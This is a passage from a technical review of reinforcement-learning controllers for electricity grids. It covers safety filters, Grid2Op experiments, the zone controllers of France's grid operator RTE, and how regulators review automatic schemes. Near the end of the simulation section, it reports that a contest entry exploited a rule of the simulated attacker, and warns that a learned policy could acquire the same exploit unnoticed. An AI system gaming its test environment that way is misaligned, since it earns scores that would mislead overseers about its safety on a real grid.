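| Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese | Largest departure from an ideal frequency filter | 39 buses | None; the filter adjusts a conventional response |

Large interconnections have tens of thousands of buses. The 793-bus result is closest to that scale, but it concerns single estimates rather than repeated control.

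### Filtering or verifying

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a filter can enforce safety without lowering the best performance a safe policy can achieve. No fixed policy can be certain of staying safe forever outside the largest control invariant set, so a filter that blocks only the moves that leave this set excludes no policy that is always safe. Nobody can calculate the set exactly for a real grid, so practical filters use a smaller one and block some safe moves.

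Those who prefer to verify the policy itself, or train it to be safe, argue that a permanent filter is one more thing that can fail. The filter needs measurements, a model and computing time during an emergency, when all three are least reliable. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier filter during training so that the finished policy can run without one. This removes the filter's delay, but the policy must then behave safely on its own in situations not included in its training.

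The strongest argument for keeping a filter is that the controller and the grid can change. A verification result applies to one set of weights and a stated range of inputs. Giraud and colleagues' proofs cover demand between 60% and 100% of nominal at each point, so they do not apply if demand reaches 105%. Retraining the controller or building a new line would require another proof. A filter checks each action the controller proposes against current conditions and does not depend on the weights, although someone still has to update its model when the grid changes.

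Engineers can use both, since a policy that has learned to stay within the limits will trigger the filter less often. But like duplicate controllers, the two can contain the same error, such as a wrong line rating in the training simulator and the filter's model. A simple relay with an independently checked rating could still catch the overload.

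## Simulation experiments: what the limits prevent and what they cost

A proof can show that a filter keeps a controller within a limit, but researchers need simulations to measure how many useful actions the filter blocks. Many experiments on overloaded lines use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator in which a controller makes a decision every five simulated minutes for days or weeks.

### Grid2Op and its contests

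At each step, the controller reads the state of the grid and may open or reconnect a line, change the output of power plants, or rearrange the connections within a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the metal bars that join its lines, plants and customers. Moving some connections to the second bar splits the substation electrically and sends power along different routes. This can relieve an overloaded line without burning extra fuel or disconnecting anyone.

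A line trips if it stays overloaded for too many steps in a row, or immediately if the overload is severe. This can start a cascade. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) explains that the run ends early if the grid can no longer meet demand. Researchers usually score a controller by how many steps the run lasts.

The simulator also limits the controller's authority. Fabrizio et al. describe a version that lets the controller change only one substation per step. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger grid, where the controller may make one substation change and one line switch per region at each step. It must then leave that substation or line unchanged for three steps.

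Grid2Op is the platform for the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, held every year from 2019 to 2023 and again in 2026. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), an entry in the first contest introduced an activation threshold that later entries adopted. The neural network stays inactive until the highest line loading passes a set value, as in the controller built by Dogoulis and Cordy. The baseline used by Zetto and colleagues sets this value at 0.98.

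An activation threshold works like the arming of a remedial action scheme (RAS), but it can take effect later. In the two-line example, the RAS is already armed when each line's loading is 0.75. A controller with a threshold of 0.98 is still idle then and activates only after one line has failed and the other is at 1.5, which is too late for the fastest problems. Designers could instead base the threshold on the loading that would follow the loss of a line, as they could with a barrier filter.

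Zetto and colleagues also use a reset threshold, below which the controller returns the grid to its normal layout. They tried values from 0.75 to 0.95 and found 0.85 the most robust. With higher values, survival dropped more often during training, perhaps because the controller restored the normal layout while the lines were still heavily loaded.

### Shortening the list of actions

A shorter action set is easier to review, but it may leave out an action that the grid needs. Zetto and colleagues tested this on a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Their controller combines a neural network with a tree search, which simulates up to 250 possible continuations before choosing an action. They compared four lists:

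| Action set | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Every substation arrangement | 405 |
| Duplicates removed | 203 |
| First stricter pruning rule | 142 |
| Second stricter pruning rule | 82 |

The duplicates are mirror images, in which everything on the first busbar is swapped with everything on the second. The swap leaves the circuit unchanged, so the controller loses no options when one of each pair is removed. The list of 203 gave the fastest and most stable training, ahead of both shorter lists. Zetto and colleagues explain that strict pruning removes unusual arrangements that can reroute power when the grid is under extreme stress. They expect larger grids to need more pruning, because the number of arrangements grows so quickly.

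The best version of the controller kept the grid in operation for an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps, or 98.43% of a four-week simulation. The average covers four training runs, each measured at its best point, so a controller taken at an arbitrary point in training would probably do worse. The improvement over the baseline's 92.83% came from a simpler reward, which gave one point for each step the grid stayed in operation. The comparison of action sets was a separate experiment, and the paper presents it as training curves without a final score for each set.

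A second experiment on the same grid shows that a controller can perform very well without the full list of actions, which suggests that pruning need not hurt performance much. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) used a reduced action set from the same earlier research as the list of 142. Its best controller survived 99.3% of the available steps and completed 96.7% of its test runs. The training method and test runs differed from those in the first experiment, so the two scores do not show which list is better.

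The kind of action on the list may matter more than the number of actions. In the tests by Zetto and colleagues, a controller trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method, survived 20.7% of the run when it could only adjust power plants and 40.3% when it could only rearrange the grid. Another learned controller survived only 1.1%, much less than the 10.5% achieved by doing nothing.

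Designers can also restrict the controller's inputs. The version that received only line loadings survived 7,340 steps at its best, slightly more than the 7,287 steps of the version that received every input, and it learned faster. A reviewer would also have far fewer combinations of inputs to consider. However, the tree search used the simulator's complete model of the grid, so the controller as a whole still depended on information that the neural network did not receive.

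### Filtering after an outage

The clearest measured benefit of a runtime filter comes from Malik, who forced a line out of service on the 14-substation grid and ran each controller for up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
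| Filtered policy | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled survival but did not remove the overloads, because blocking a harmful action does not relieve a line the outage has already overloaded.

In the hierarchical design, one layer chooses a switching goal from a prepared list and another, the filter, checks whether the goal is safe. The filter blocked only one proposal per four runs of this controller, so most of the improvement from 158 to 200 steps probably came from the better policy. Malik does not report how the hierarchical policy performed without the filter after an outage, a result that would have settled the question.

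The small action set also limits how far these results apply. According to the appendix, the controller could only do nothing or open one line. After an outage, opening another line usually leaves less capacity for the same power. The unfiltered policy may therefore have failed early because nearly every available action was harmful. A controller that never acted might have lasted as long as the filtered one, but the stress test did not include such a controller.

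Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. All four versions, including the unfiltered policy, survived the full 200 steps, so the filter did not improve survival. The highest line loading averaged 0.88 for the unfiltered policy, 0.91 for the version with only a filter, and 0.87 for the hierarchical version with a filter. The filter blocked 18.8 proposals per run in the filter-only version and 12.4 in the hierarchical one.

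The 17-hour run without a forced outage may have been too easy a test. The larger-grid averages also appear to come from only five runs, and the paper describes the filter-only controller as a learned policy in one place and as random choice in another. It also contains a leftover instruction to insert the charts. Before anyone relies on the numbers, someone should repeat the experiment with longer runs, a do-nothing controller and actions that can relieve an overload.

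### A policy small enough to read

A more severe limit is to replace the neural network with rules that a person can read. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network with PPO, recorded its choices whenever a line was loaded above 0.85, and fitted a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain line is connected to the first busbar, and each path ends in a leaf that names one action. They limited the tree to 100 leaves, and its longest path has 18 questions.

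They tested the controllers on 100 runs of three weeks that they had kept out of training:

| Controller | Runs completed | Average steps survived (of 6,048) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 1,584 |
| Original network | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |
| 100 larger trees voting together | 59 | 4,728 |

The tree therefore lasted longer than the network it copied. The voting trees had about 190,000 nodes in total but did no better in this test than the single tree, which had 199.

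Copying alone would not normally improve a policy. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network's training was incomplete and that it still chose actions partly at random, while the tree always gives the same answer to the same measurements. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing the randomness, which they could also have done by making the network always take its most probable action. The comparison involves only one trained network. Degenkolb and colleagues' best controller completed nearly all of its test runs on the same grid, so a tree that copied a stronger network might well perform worse than that network.

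The tree could be small because the task was repetitive. Of the 219 available actions, the network selected two far more often than any others, and each of these rearranges one substation. In the top part of the tree, one leaf covers about 90% of the recorded cases and outputs the more common of the two actions.

The tree was readable but not always safe. In one run that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. Grid2Op tolerates short overloads, so this did not lower the survival score. An engineer reading the tree might not have foreseen the overload, because most of the tree's important questions concern how the substations are arranged, not how heavily the lines are loaded, and the same arrangement can be safe at night but dangerous at peak demand. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend putting separate action filters and a fallback around the tree.

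### Limits in frequency and voltage control

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a filter on a learned replacement for automatic generation control (AGC). The test grid represents northeastern North America with 140 buses and 48 generators. A neural network trained on records of a conventional AGC program proposed new outputs every tenth of a second. The filter estimated the resulting line flows and frequency, and if either broke a limit, the conventional program took over for that step.

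In the first version, the network proposed complete output levels, some of them thousands of megawatts away from the current ones. The filter rejected every proposal, so the conventional program set all the output levels. Shamseldein then had the network propose changes in output and penalized large changes during training. The rejection rate fell to about 1%.

The rate rose when conditions changed. The table shows the results for different values of the inertia constant *H*, which determines how fast frequency falls after a loss of generation.

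| Inertia constant *H* | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| 5.2 seconds | 99.9% |
| 4.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| 3.1 seconds (main test case) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 seconds | 11.5% |

Shamseldein attributes the high rejection rates to unfamiliar conditions, since the network learned on the grid with *H* at about 3.1 seconds. But the training records also varied *H* between 3 and 8 seconds. That range includes both values at which nearly all proposals were rejected and excludes 2.1 seconds, so something else must have contributed. Retraining also made a large difference to the rejection rate. One retrained network, tested at several control speeds, had 95% to 100% of its proposals rejected.

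The fallback kept the simulated grid within its limits in all these cases. A bad network was therefore harmless but useless, and the operator would have been running conventional AGC, possibly without realizing it. A control room could easily display a rising rejection rate as a warning.

The filter's settings were very loose. It let a generator change its output by up to 300 MW in a tenth of a second, whereas the units in the earlier AGC example could change their output by 4 MW per minute. The low rejection rate therefore does not show that the network's proposals would suit real power plants.

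Requiring stability during training can also prevent growing swings in frequency. Kamal and colleagues first tried to copy their optimization program with a simple linear controller. Without a stability requirement, the controller kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the swings that followed grew. With the requirement, the frequency settled. Both controllers would have passed a test that ended after the first dip.

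The linear controller could not copy the optimizer when the size of the disturbance varied, so Kamal and colleagues switched to a neural network. In a detailed simulation of a small grid, a 0.75 MW disturbance lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the network and about 59.5 Hz with it. They did not test the same network without the stability requirement, so the experiment does not measure how much the requirement reduced the network's performance.

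Simulations by Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese confirmed that frequency can cross its limit when a filter is too slow or the inverters are already at full output.

Experiments on voltage show why a penalty in training cannot replace a limit enforced during operation. *PowerZooJax* (2026) compares several controllers on a local network under unusually heavy demand. An ordinary learned controller left voltage outside its limits for an average of 0.23 steps per run, compared with 0.33 for a conventional droop controller and 0.93 with no control. A version trained with an explicit constraint on violations averaged 0.83, barely better than no control. It had learned to stay within the limit under its training conditions, but nothing enforced the limit when demand rose.

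In two other studies, controllers with a filter did better than those with only a penalty. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), a learned controller with a layer that corrected unsafe actions received a higher training reward than two that were only penalized for voltage violations. Part of that advantage came from avoiding the penalties themselves. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, built a filter into a frequency controller for a 9-bus grid. This controller outperformed a penalty-only version and cost less to run than a conventional linear controller with the same safety guarantee.

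### The cost in survival and computing time

Limiting the number of actions per step is attractive to a reviewer, who then has fewer combinations to check. Dogoulis and Cordy allowed their controller one switching action at a time on a 118-bus grid, although the rules permitted up to three line actions and three substation actions. They ran five one-week episodes of 2,017 steps:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Decision time per step |
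|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13 | 0.006 ms |
| Standard PPO | 113 | 18 ms |
| One action from a shortlist of 512 | 435 | 32 ms |
| Specialized controller derived from a contest winner | 718 | 81 ms |

Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap between 435 and 718 steps to their limit of one action at a time. The specialized controller also had an action list and rules of thumb tailored to this grid, so the limit's share of the gap is unknown. They could measure it by letting their controller take several actions at once.

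The shortlist itself reduced performance only slightly on smaller grids. On the 14-substation grid, a controller that simulated a shortlist of 64 of the 209 actions kept the grid running as long as one that simulated them all, and used about a sixth of the computing time. On the 36-substation grid, a controller with a shortlist of 512 out of nearly 67,000 actions achieved about 95% of the reward.

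The most restrictive choice would be to use no learned policy at all, and by the contest's own measures this reduces performance surprisingly little. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 contest with a controller that has no learned decision rule. It uses an optimization program and prepared lists to find promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios on a 118-bus grid and ranked among the top five entries. Zetto and colleagues reached a similar view using a tree search, which survived 7,220 steps without guidance from the neural network and 7,250 with it. They suggest that the search and the physics may matter more than the learned policy.

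Simulation-based controllers are easier to question, because an engineer can see which outcome the program predicted for each action. But like runtime filters, they need an accurate model and computing time during an emergency, whereas a learned policy does most of its computing in advance. The tree-search controller of Zetto and colleagues took about 40 million training steps. The best PPO version, which survived 91.8% of the run, took about 100,000. An operator who had to retrain after every change to the grid would have to repeat those steps each time.

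Replacing a network with a small tree saved little time in the tests by Dmitruka and Freivalds, because the simulator took up most of the running time. Dividing their total running times by the number of steps gives about 3.1 milliseconds per step for the network and 3.0 for the tree. In the AGC experiment, Shamseldein reports that proposing and checking an action took about 10 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 for the conventional program. Both are fast enough for AGC, which normally sends orders every few seconds.

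### The cost in money and lost load

Few of these experiments report costs in a form that a utility could use. Generation cost 1.9% more with Shamseldein's learned controller than with conventional AGC, but costs varied by about 12% between runs, so the difference may be chance. The totals are also unrealistically high, at more than $11 million for runs of 40 seconds. The controller reduced the area control error, but that error was already close to zero.

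A learned controller can still outperform a conventional one under a well-chosen restriction. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) keeps the structure of a conventional frequency controller and lets a neural network learn only part of it. After a simulated disturbance, the learned version settled in 4.4 seconds instead of 7.1, and its control cost was 8% lower. This comparison doesn't show how well a network without that structure could have performed.

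Lost load is the harm that matters most to customers, but survival scores do not measure it. Suppose a controller could save a grid with 1,000 MW of demand by disconnecting 50 MW for an hour. Under Grid2Op's usual rules, failing to supply part of the demand can end the run, so the controller could score no better than one that let the whole grid collapse. Training on such a score does not reward a controller for learning when a small disconnection is worthwhile.

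*RL2Grid* (2025), a set of training tasks built on Grid2Op, treats unserved demand as a safety violation instead. It counts the steps on which generation falls short of demand, so a shortage of 1 MW counts the same as one of 500 MW. It also adds up violations over a whole run to suit common training methods, although real grids must meet this limit at every moment. If it measured unserved demand in megawatt-hours, researchers could compare a learned controller with the load-shedding relays that utilities already use.

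### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op calculates a new steady state every five minutes, so it does not model the seconds in which generators fall out of step, voltage collapses or load-shedding relays act. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) notes that controllers from the contests mainly deal with overloaded lines and do not assess stability. A switching action could score well in the simulator and still cause a real grid to lose synchronism before the next step.

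Faster simulators have weaknesses too. Shamseldein's simulator forces supply and demand to balance at every step, which keeps frequency close to 60 Hz whatever the controller does, so it is a weak test of a frequency controller. The simulator also found no solution for 19 of the 20 line failures that Shamseldein tried. The tests left out delayed and corrupted measurements, which have caused real AGC failures.

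The voltage tests in *PowerZooJax* never produced a voltage above normal, even after the researchers doubled the solar capacity. The tests could show whether a controller copes with low voltage, but not whether it would have helped in Spain's 2025 blackout.

Simulated emergencies can also follow rules that a controller can exploit. In the 2026 contest, a simulated opponent disconnects lines at random times, but it cancels an attack if one of its possible targets in that region is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this and had their controller keep one of these target lines disconnected in each region whenever the grid was calm enough. This appears to have contributed to their score of 189 completed scenarios. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not stop a storm from bringing down another, and it would leave less spare capacity when that happened. The researchers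 disclose the strategy, but a neural network could learn it from the same simulator without anyone noticing.

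## Review in practice: a learned controller whose limits can be checked

The companies that would run a learned controller mostly want AI to advise the people in their control rooms. Regulators expect much the same, although few binding rules mention AI. In France, however, automatic controllers that compute their own actions already have authority over small parts of the grid, and a learned controller could operate within similar limits.

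### What operators and regulators accept

PJM has taken the clearest position. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. PJM wants AI to improve forecasts, plan outages, check how well power plants follow instructions and help train operators. It already uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants. None of these tasks involves sending commands to grid equipment.

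ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a way to give operators faster recommendations at critical moments. ERCOT already uses one tool to forecast the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and another to look for unusual market prices. It leaves more room for automation than PJM does, because it also hopes that AI will reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. But it warns that engineers may not trust a recommendation if they can't see how the model produced it.

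Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, also wants people to review what AI recommends. Its analyst Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators. As a teaching example, Dziho trained a model to predict which points on a small test network would have voltage problems. Of the 45 points tested, 21 had problems. The model found 16, missed five and raised two false alarms. An operator who checked every warning could have dismissed the false alarms but would have had no reason to look at the five missed points, so this kind of review improves security more than dependability.

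In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a 2025 white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues find no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expect standards to lag behind its use. They would accept more automation where mistakes do little harm, such as in energy reports for customers. For actions with serious consequences, such as autonomous protection, they suggest that a system may need a fallback and a way to control it manually.

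The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the design and test for accuracy and robustness. The system must also log events automatically and let people oversee and stop it. A congestion controller may or may not count as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes these components as protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function. That description fits a controller that prevents damage to lines better than one that only lowers costs. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

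### RTE's zone controllers

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has decided not to build enough lines for every hour of peak wind and solar output. When lines would otherwise overload, it temporarily cuts the output of some plants and compensates their owners (RTE, 2025). According to RTE's estimate in *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, the policy provided 18 GW of grid capacity between 2021 and 2024 and avoided about €1.8 billion of new investment, while the cuts cost about €15 million a year.

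RTE is installing automatic controllers, known as NAZA, that can make these cuts across a whole zone. The number in service rose from three at the end of 2022 to 15 at the end of 2024. CRE's yearly targets would add 50 more by the end of 2028.

In *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, Parisot (2025) describes controllers that each cover about ten substations and respond within seconds. The control centre plans further ahead, coordinates the zones and gives each controller its set points. Separate protection in the substations responds within milliseconds as a last resort.

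The controllers use model predictive control. At each step, each controller uses a model of the local grid to plan several actions ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. Suppose a line is carrying 5 MW too much, and each megawatt cut at a nearby wind farm takes half a megawatt off the line. The controller orders a 10 MW cut, measures the new flow and adjusts the cut if the model was slightly wrong.

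Planning ahead also helps when the available actions differ in speed. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018) describes a controller that combines fast batteries with slower cuts in generation. A battery can absorb the excess power while the cuts take effect. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) reports that engineers have since tested congestion management within NAZA during Ringo, a French battery project.

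NAZA is a useful precedent for learned controllers because RTE lets a program decide in real time which plants to cut and by how much. The program's authority is limited to one zone, and other equipment still protects the lines if it makes a mistake. However, NAZA's actions come from an optimization, not a trained policy, so it is not itself a learned controller. PJM, ERCOT and Texas RE do not describe one in closed-loop service on a transmission grid either.

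Such a controller can lose effectiveness as the grid changes. Low-voltage solar capacity on the network of Enedis, France's main distribution company, grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024. Most of these small plants cannot receive orders to reduce output. CRE reports that in some places the controllable plants no longer provide enough relief. RTE and Enedis have begun paying volunteers to accept devices that limit their output.

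The controllers also depend on RTE's existing remote-control network for measurements and orders. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun, 2026) linked simulators of the grid, the communication network and the controller to study what happens when communications fail. A learned controller would need the same kind of test, because even a well-chosen order can do harm if it arrives late.

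SSEN, which runs local networks in northern Scotland, uses a simple failure state in its own zone scheme. If communication with a generator fails, the scheme requires that generator to stop exporting. This protects the lines but loses the generator's output. The rule would be riskier if one fault could cut off many sites, since losing ten wind farms producing 30 MW each would take 300 MW off the grid at once.

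### Advice or bounded action

An operator who reviews each recommendation may have information that the controller lacks, such as the location of a repair crew. The technology is also immature. *RL2Grid*, whose contributors include staff from RTE and from the grid operators of Britain and eastern Germany, concludes that existing reinforcement learning methods struggle with uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits.

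But approval is a weak safeguard if the operator has no time to check the advice. A person with two minutes to decide cannot compare hundreds of alternatives, and may start to approve every recommendation. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI could leave people without an understanding of the system it depends on.

Requiring an operator's approval may also exempt a learned controller from the formal review it would face if it acted alone. Under the list of exclusions that WECC reproduces, an automatic sequence that only an operator can start is not by itself a remedial action scheme (RAS). A bad switching action would do the same damage with or without that approval.

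The choice depends partly on how many decisions the operator must make at once. Suppose an overloaded line can stay in service for 15 minutes and a power plant needs four minutes to reduce its output. An operator who spends three minutes on the advice still has eight minutes to spare. If a storm overloads lines in six zones and the operator handles them one at a time, the last decision comes after 18 minutes, which is too late. Bounded automatic action is easiest to justify when many lines overload together, as in the storm. With a single overload, waiting for approval does little harm, and the logs from a period of advice would record how often operators disagreed with the controller.

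### An illustrative specification

The specification below is an invented example. It assumes a zone with 20 lines that can each carry up to 1.2 times their normal limit for 15 minutes. After one line fails, a learned policy chooses how to relieve any overload on the others. A separate program with no neural network enforces the limits.

| Limit | Illustrative setting |
|---|---|
| Arming | The calculated line loading after the worst single outage is between 1 and 1.2, all measurements are less than 10 seconds old, and the fallback is in service |
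| Trigger | Two independent signals confirm that one of the 20 lines has opened, and the loading of another line is above 1 |
| Action list | 203 actions: 155 substation arrangements, and 48 reductions in output (10, 20, 30 or 40 MW at each of 12 plants) |
| Size and ramp caps | At most 40 MW, at no more than 10 MW per minute |
| Actions before re-arming | One |
| Expiry | The controller may act only within 60 seconds of the trigger |
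| Fallback | A conventional RAS trips a preselected plant if any loading exceeds 1.2, or if one is still above 1 six minutes after the trigger |
| Logs | Measurements, arming status, proposal, command, result and policy version, stored on a separate computer |
| Operator disarm | A switch cuts the controller's command path but leaves the fallback in service |

The time limits must be compatible. The controller has one minute to choose, and the largest reduction takes another four. The fallback checks the result after six minutes, leaving nine minutes before the overloaded line must come out of service. The expiry time prevents an order that was sensible just after the outage from taking effect after the grid has changed.

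Before the controller is re-armed, a dispatcher or the separate program should take new measurements and repeat every arming check. If the controller could re-arm itself immediately, it could act repeatedly despite the limit of one action, just as automatic generation control could exceed its range by resetting its own base points.

The fallback must not share the controller's command path. Otherwise, a dispatcher who disarmed a misbehaving controller would also disable the scheme that protects the lines from it.

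### Assuming the worst action

With these limits in place, a reviewer can ignore the policy and assume that it always picks the most harmful action on the list. The test starts from a snapshot, which is a record of demand, generation and switch positions at one moment. It then has four steps:

1. Remove one of the 20 lines in a simulator.
2. Apply one of the 203 actions and calculate the line loadings and voltages.
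3. If the fallback would operate, apply it and calculate them again.
4. Record a failure if any loading exceeds 1.2, if the fallback leaves a loading above 1, or if any voltage is outside its limits.

Repeating this for every combination takes 20 × 203 = 4,060 cases. At 10 milliseconds per case, one processor finishes in 41 seconds. Another 203 cases with every line in service cover inadvertent operation.

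Suppose one outage raises the loading of a nearby line to 1.1. The best action would lower it to 0.92, but the worst would raise it to 1.32. The case fails even if the policy never chose the worst action in training. The simplest remedy is to forbid it after that outage, which leaves 4,059 permitted combinations.

The engineers could instead arm the controller only at lower flows. If loadings are proportional to flow, a 10% reduction would bring the worst result down to 1.19, and the case would pass. But the outage alone would then produce a loading of 0.99, so the controller would have no overload to relieve.

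The test result applies to any policy, even one that chooses at random, as long as the separate program enforces the limits. A reviewer therefore needs to trust that program and the grid model but doesn't need to understand the neural network.

The limit on successive actions keeps the test small. The table shows how large the test would be if the controller could choose freely several times in a row.

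| Actions in a row | Sequences per outage | Cases for 20 outages | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 4,060 | 41 seconds |
| 2 | 41,209 | 824,180 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 8,365,427 | About 167 million | 19 days |
| 4 | About 1.7 billion | About 34 billion | 11 years |

Many of these sequences end with the same layout, so engineers could skip some of them, and they could also use more processors. But each extra action multiplies the work by 203. These figures also cover only steady-state calculations. A simulation that checks whether generators stay in step might take 10 seconds. At that speed, the 4,060 single-action cases would take about 11 hours, and the three-action sequences would take 53 years.

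One snapshot cannot represent a whole year. Testing every hour of 12 typical days would need 288 snapshots and about 1.2 million cases, which one processor could finish in just over three hours. Even then, the grid will sometimes be in a state that nobody tested.

Engineers could deal with this by making the test an arming condition. The control centre's computer would repeat the 4,060 steady-state cases every five minutes with current measurements and arm the controller only if they all passed. Unlike a runtime filter that has to check a proposal during an emergency, this test would finish before any line failed.

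### What the test misses

The test never runs the policy, so a policy that never acted would pass as easily as a good one. With such a policy, the fallback would relieve each overload by tripping a plant, the disruption the controller is supposed to prevent. To find out whether the controller is worth having, engineers would need to simulate the policy and later study its logs.

A tested action can also do harm if it is badly timed. In each tested case, the action follows a single outage on an otherwise unchanged grid, but a second line might fail while a plant is still reducing its output. Engineers can add the loss of each of the other 19 lines after each action, which creates 77,140 cases and takes about 13 minutes. Covering every possible delay would be harder, such as one that causes a substation to be rearranged just as relays reconnect a nearby line.

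Other automatic schemes might act at the same time. Enedis's Reflex programme, for example, can also order renewable plants to reduce output. CRE told RTE and Enedis to make the zone controllers compatible with Reflex by January 2026, and to publish rules by September 2026 for handling simultaneous requests. In the illustrative zone, adding five nearby schemes, each of which might operate or stay idle, would multiply the 4,060 cases by 32, to about 130,000. That is still manageable, but the schemes could also act in different orders, which would add more cases.

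The arming program needs independent measurements more than the neural network does. If a faulty meter affects only the network's inputs, the worst-action test already covers the result, because it allows for any choice on the list. But if the meter affects the arming program's inputs, the controller may act in grid conditions for which nobody would have approved it.

The test also treats each zone separately, although identical controllers can all fail from the same cause. If RTE meets its targets, France will have 65 zone controllers by the end of 2028. If each zone instead used a copy of the illustrative controller, a single software error could trigger them all. Together they could remove 2,600 MW within five minutes, even though each stayed within its 40 MW cap. Preventing this would require a separate limit on the total across all zones.

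### The file for the reviewer

The illustrative controller would probably count as a RAS in North America if it acted without approval, because it detects predetermined outages and then adjusts generation or reconfigures the network. Its owner would then have to send the reliability coordinator the information that NERC lists in Attachment 1 of PRC-012-2. Much of the specification fits that list directly.

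| Information in Attachment 1 | Entry for the illustrative controller |
|---|---|
| Contingencies and grid conditions | The 20 outages and the arming range |
| Actions | The 203 listed actions, with their size and ramp caps |
| Summary of technical studies | The snapshots, their dates and the worst-action results |
| Effect of inadvertent operation | The 203 cases with every line in service |
| Interactions with other schemes | The cases that include nearby schemes |
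| Detection logic and settings | The arming and trigger program, and the policy version |
| Effect of a single component failure | Results with the controller silent, and with one part of the fallback broken |
| Functional testing process | Tests with false triggers, forbidden commands and lost communications |

The reviewer's checklist in Attachment 2 includes a requirement that is harder to satisfy, to verify that the scheme's logic correctly matches actions to events and conditions. For the learned controller, a reviewer could verify that the separate program permits only suitable actions after each outage, but not that the network chooses the best of them. The reviewer would have to decide whether that is enough. The case for accepting it is stronger when the fallback can meet the performance requirements alone.

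NERC recommends a review panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, but does not mention machine learning. Such a panel could still judge the worst-action test, which uses the same kind of grid simulation as any other RAS study. It would need outside help to assess claims about the policy's performance.

Once the controller enters service, its logs become part of the evidence. Within 120 days of a scheme operating or failing to operate, its owner must help determine whether the right conditions triggered it, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it did any harm. A learned policy has no written response to use in judging whether it responded as designed. Investigators could instead check that the command obeyed every limit, and replay the saved measurements through the same policy version to see whether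 it produced the same choice.

### Whether retraining needs a new review

An owner must obtain a new review before putting a "functionally modified" scheme into service. NERC's definition of that term covers changes to the scheme's actions, its level of redundancy, the conditions or contingencies it monitors, its hardware (beyond like-for-like replacement), and its logic (beyond correcting errors), but does not mention training.

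An owner could argue that retraining a neural network only changes settings, because its weights are numbers in a fixed calculation. In one of NERC's examples, lowering an arming threshold from 500 to 450 MW is not a functional modification if nothing else changes.

The rules for replacing relays, however, suggest that retraining should require a new review. Engineers may replace an old relay with a modern one without a new review if they use only the same functions, but adding new logic makes the replacement a functional modification. Retraining can change which action follows any set of measurements, so it is more like adding logic than changing a threshold. The exemption for correcting errors does not fit well either, because retraining a network to remove one bad response may change many good ones.

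Whether a retrained policy needs a new review should depend on what the reviewer relied on. If approval rested only on the worst-action test and the fallback, all of that evidence would remain valid after retraining. If it also rested on, for example, a finding that the policy relieved 95% of overloads without the fallback, that finding would apply only to the old weights. The owner and reviewer could agree in advance on a fixed set of simulations that each new version must pass, with a full review of any version that fails. Under a comparable rule in the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

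Without such an agreement, frequent retraining would be impractical. WECC's review panel typically meets three times a year, and NERC allows the coordinator four months for a review. An owner who retrained the policy every month would have several newer versions ready before the first one was approved.

Some changes would need a review under either interpretation. Adding a 204th action changes the action set, although the reviewer would have to check only 21 more cases per snapshot, one for each outage and one with every line in service. Giving the network a new measurement might also count as a change to the conditions that the scheme monitors.

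### What the controller could no longer do

Nearly every limit that simplifies the review also removes a possible response:

| Limit | Capability lost |
|---|---|
| Arming range | Improving the layout on quiet days, or helping with the most severe overloads |
| Listed triggers | Responding to an event that nobody studied |
| Action list | Finding a new arrangement, or disconnecting a few customers to save the rest |
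| Size and ramp caps | Making a large or fast change in generation |
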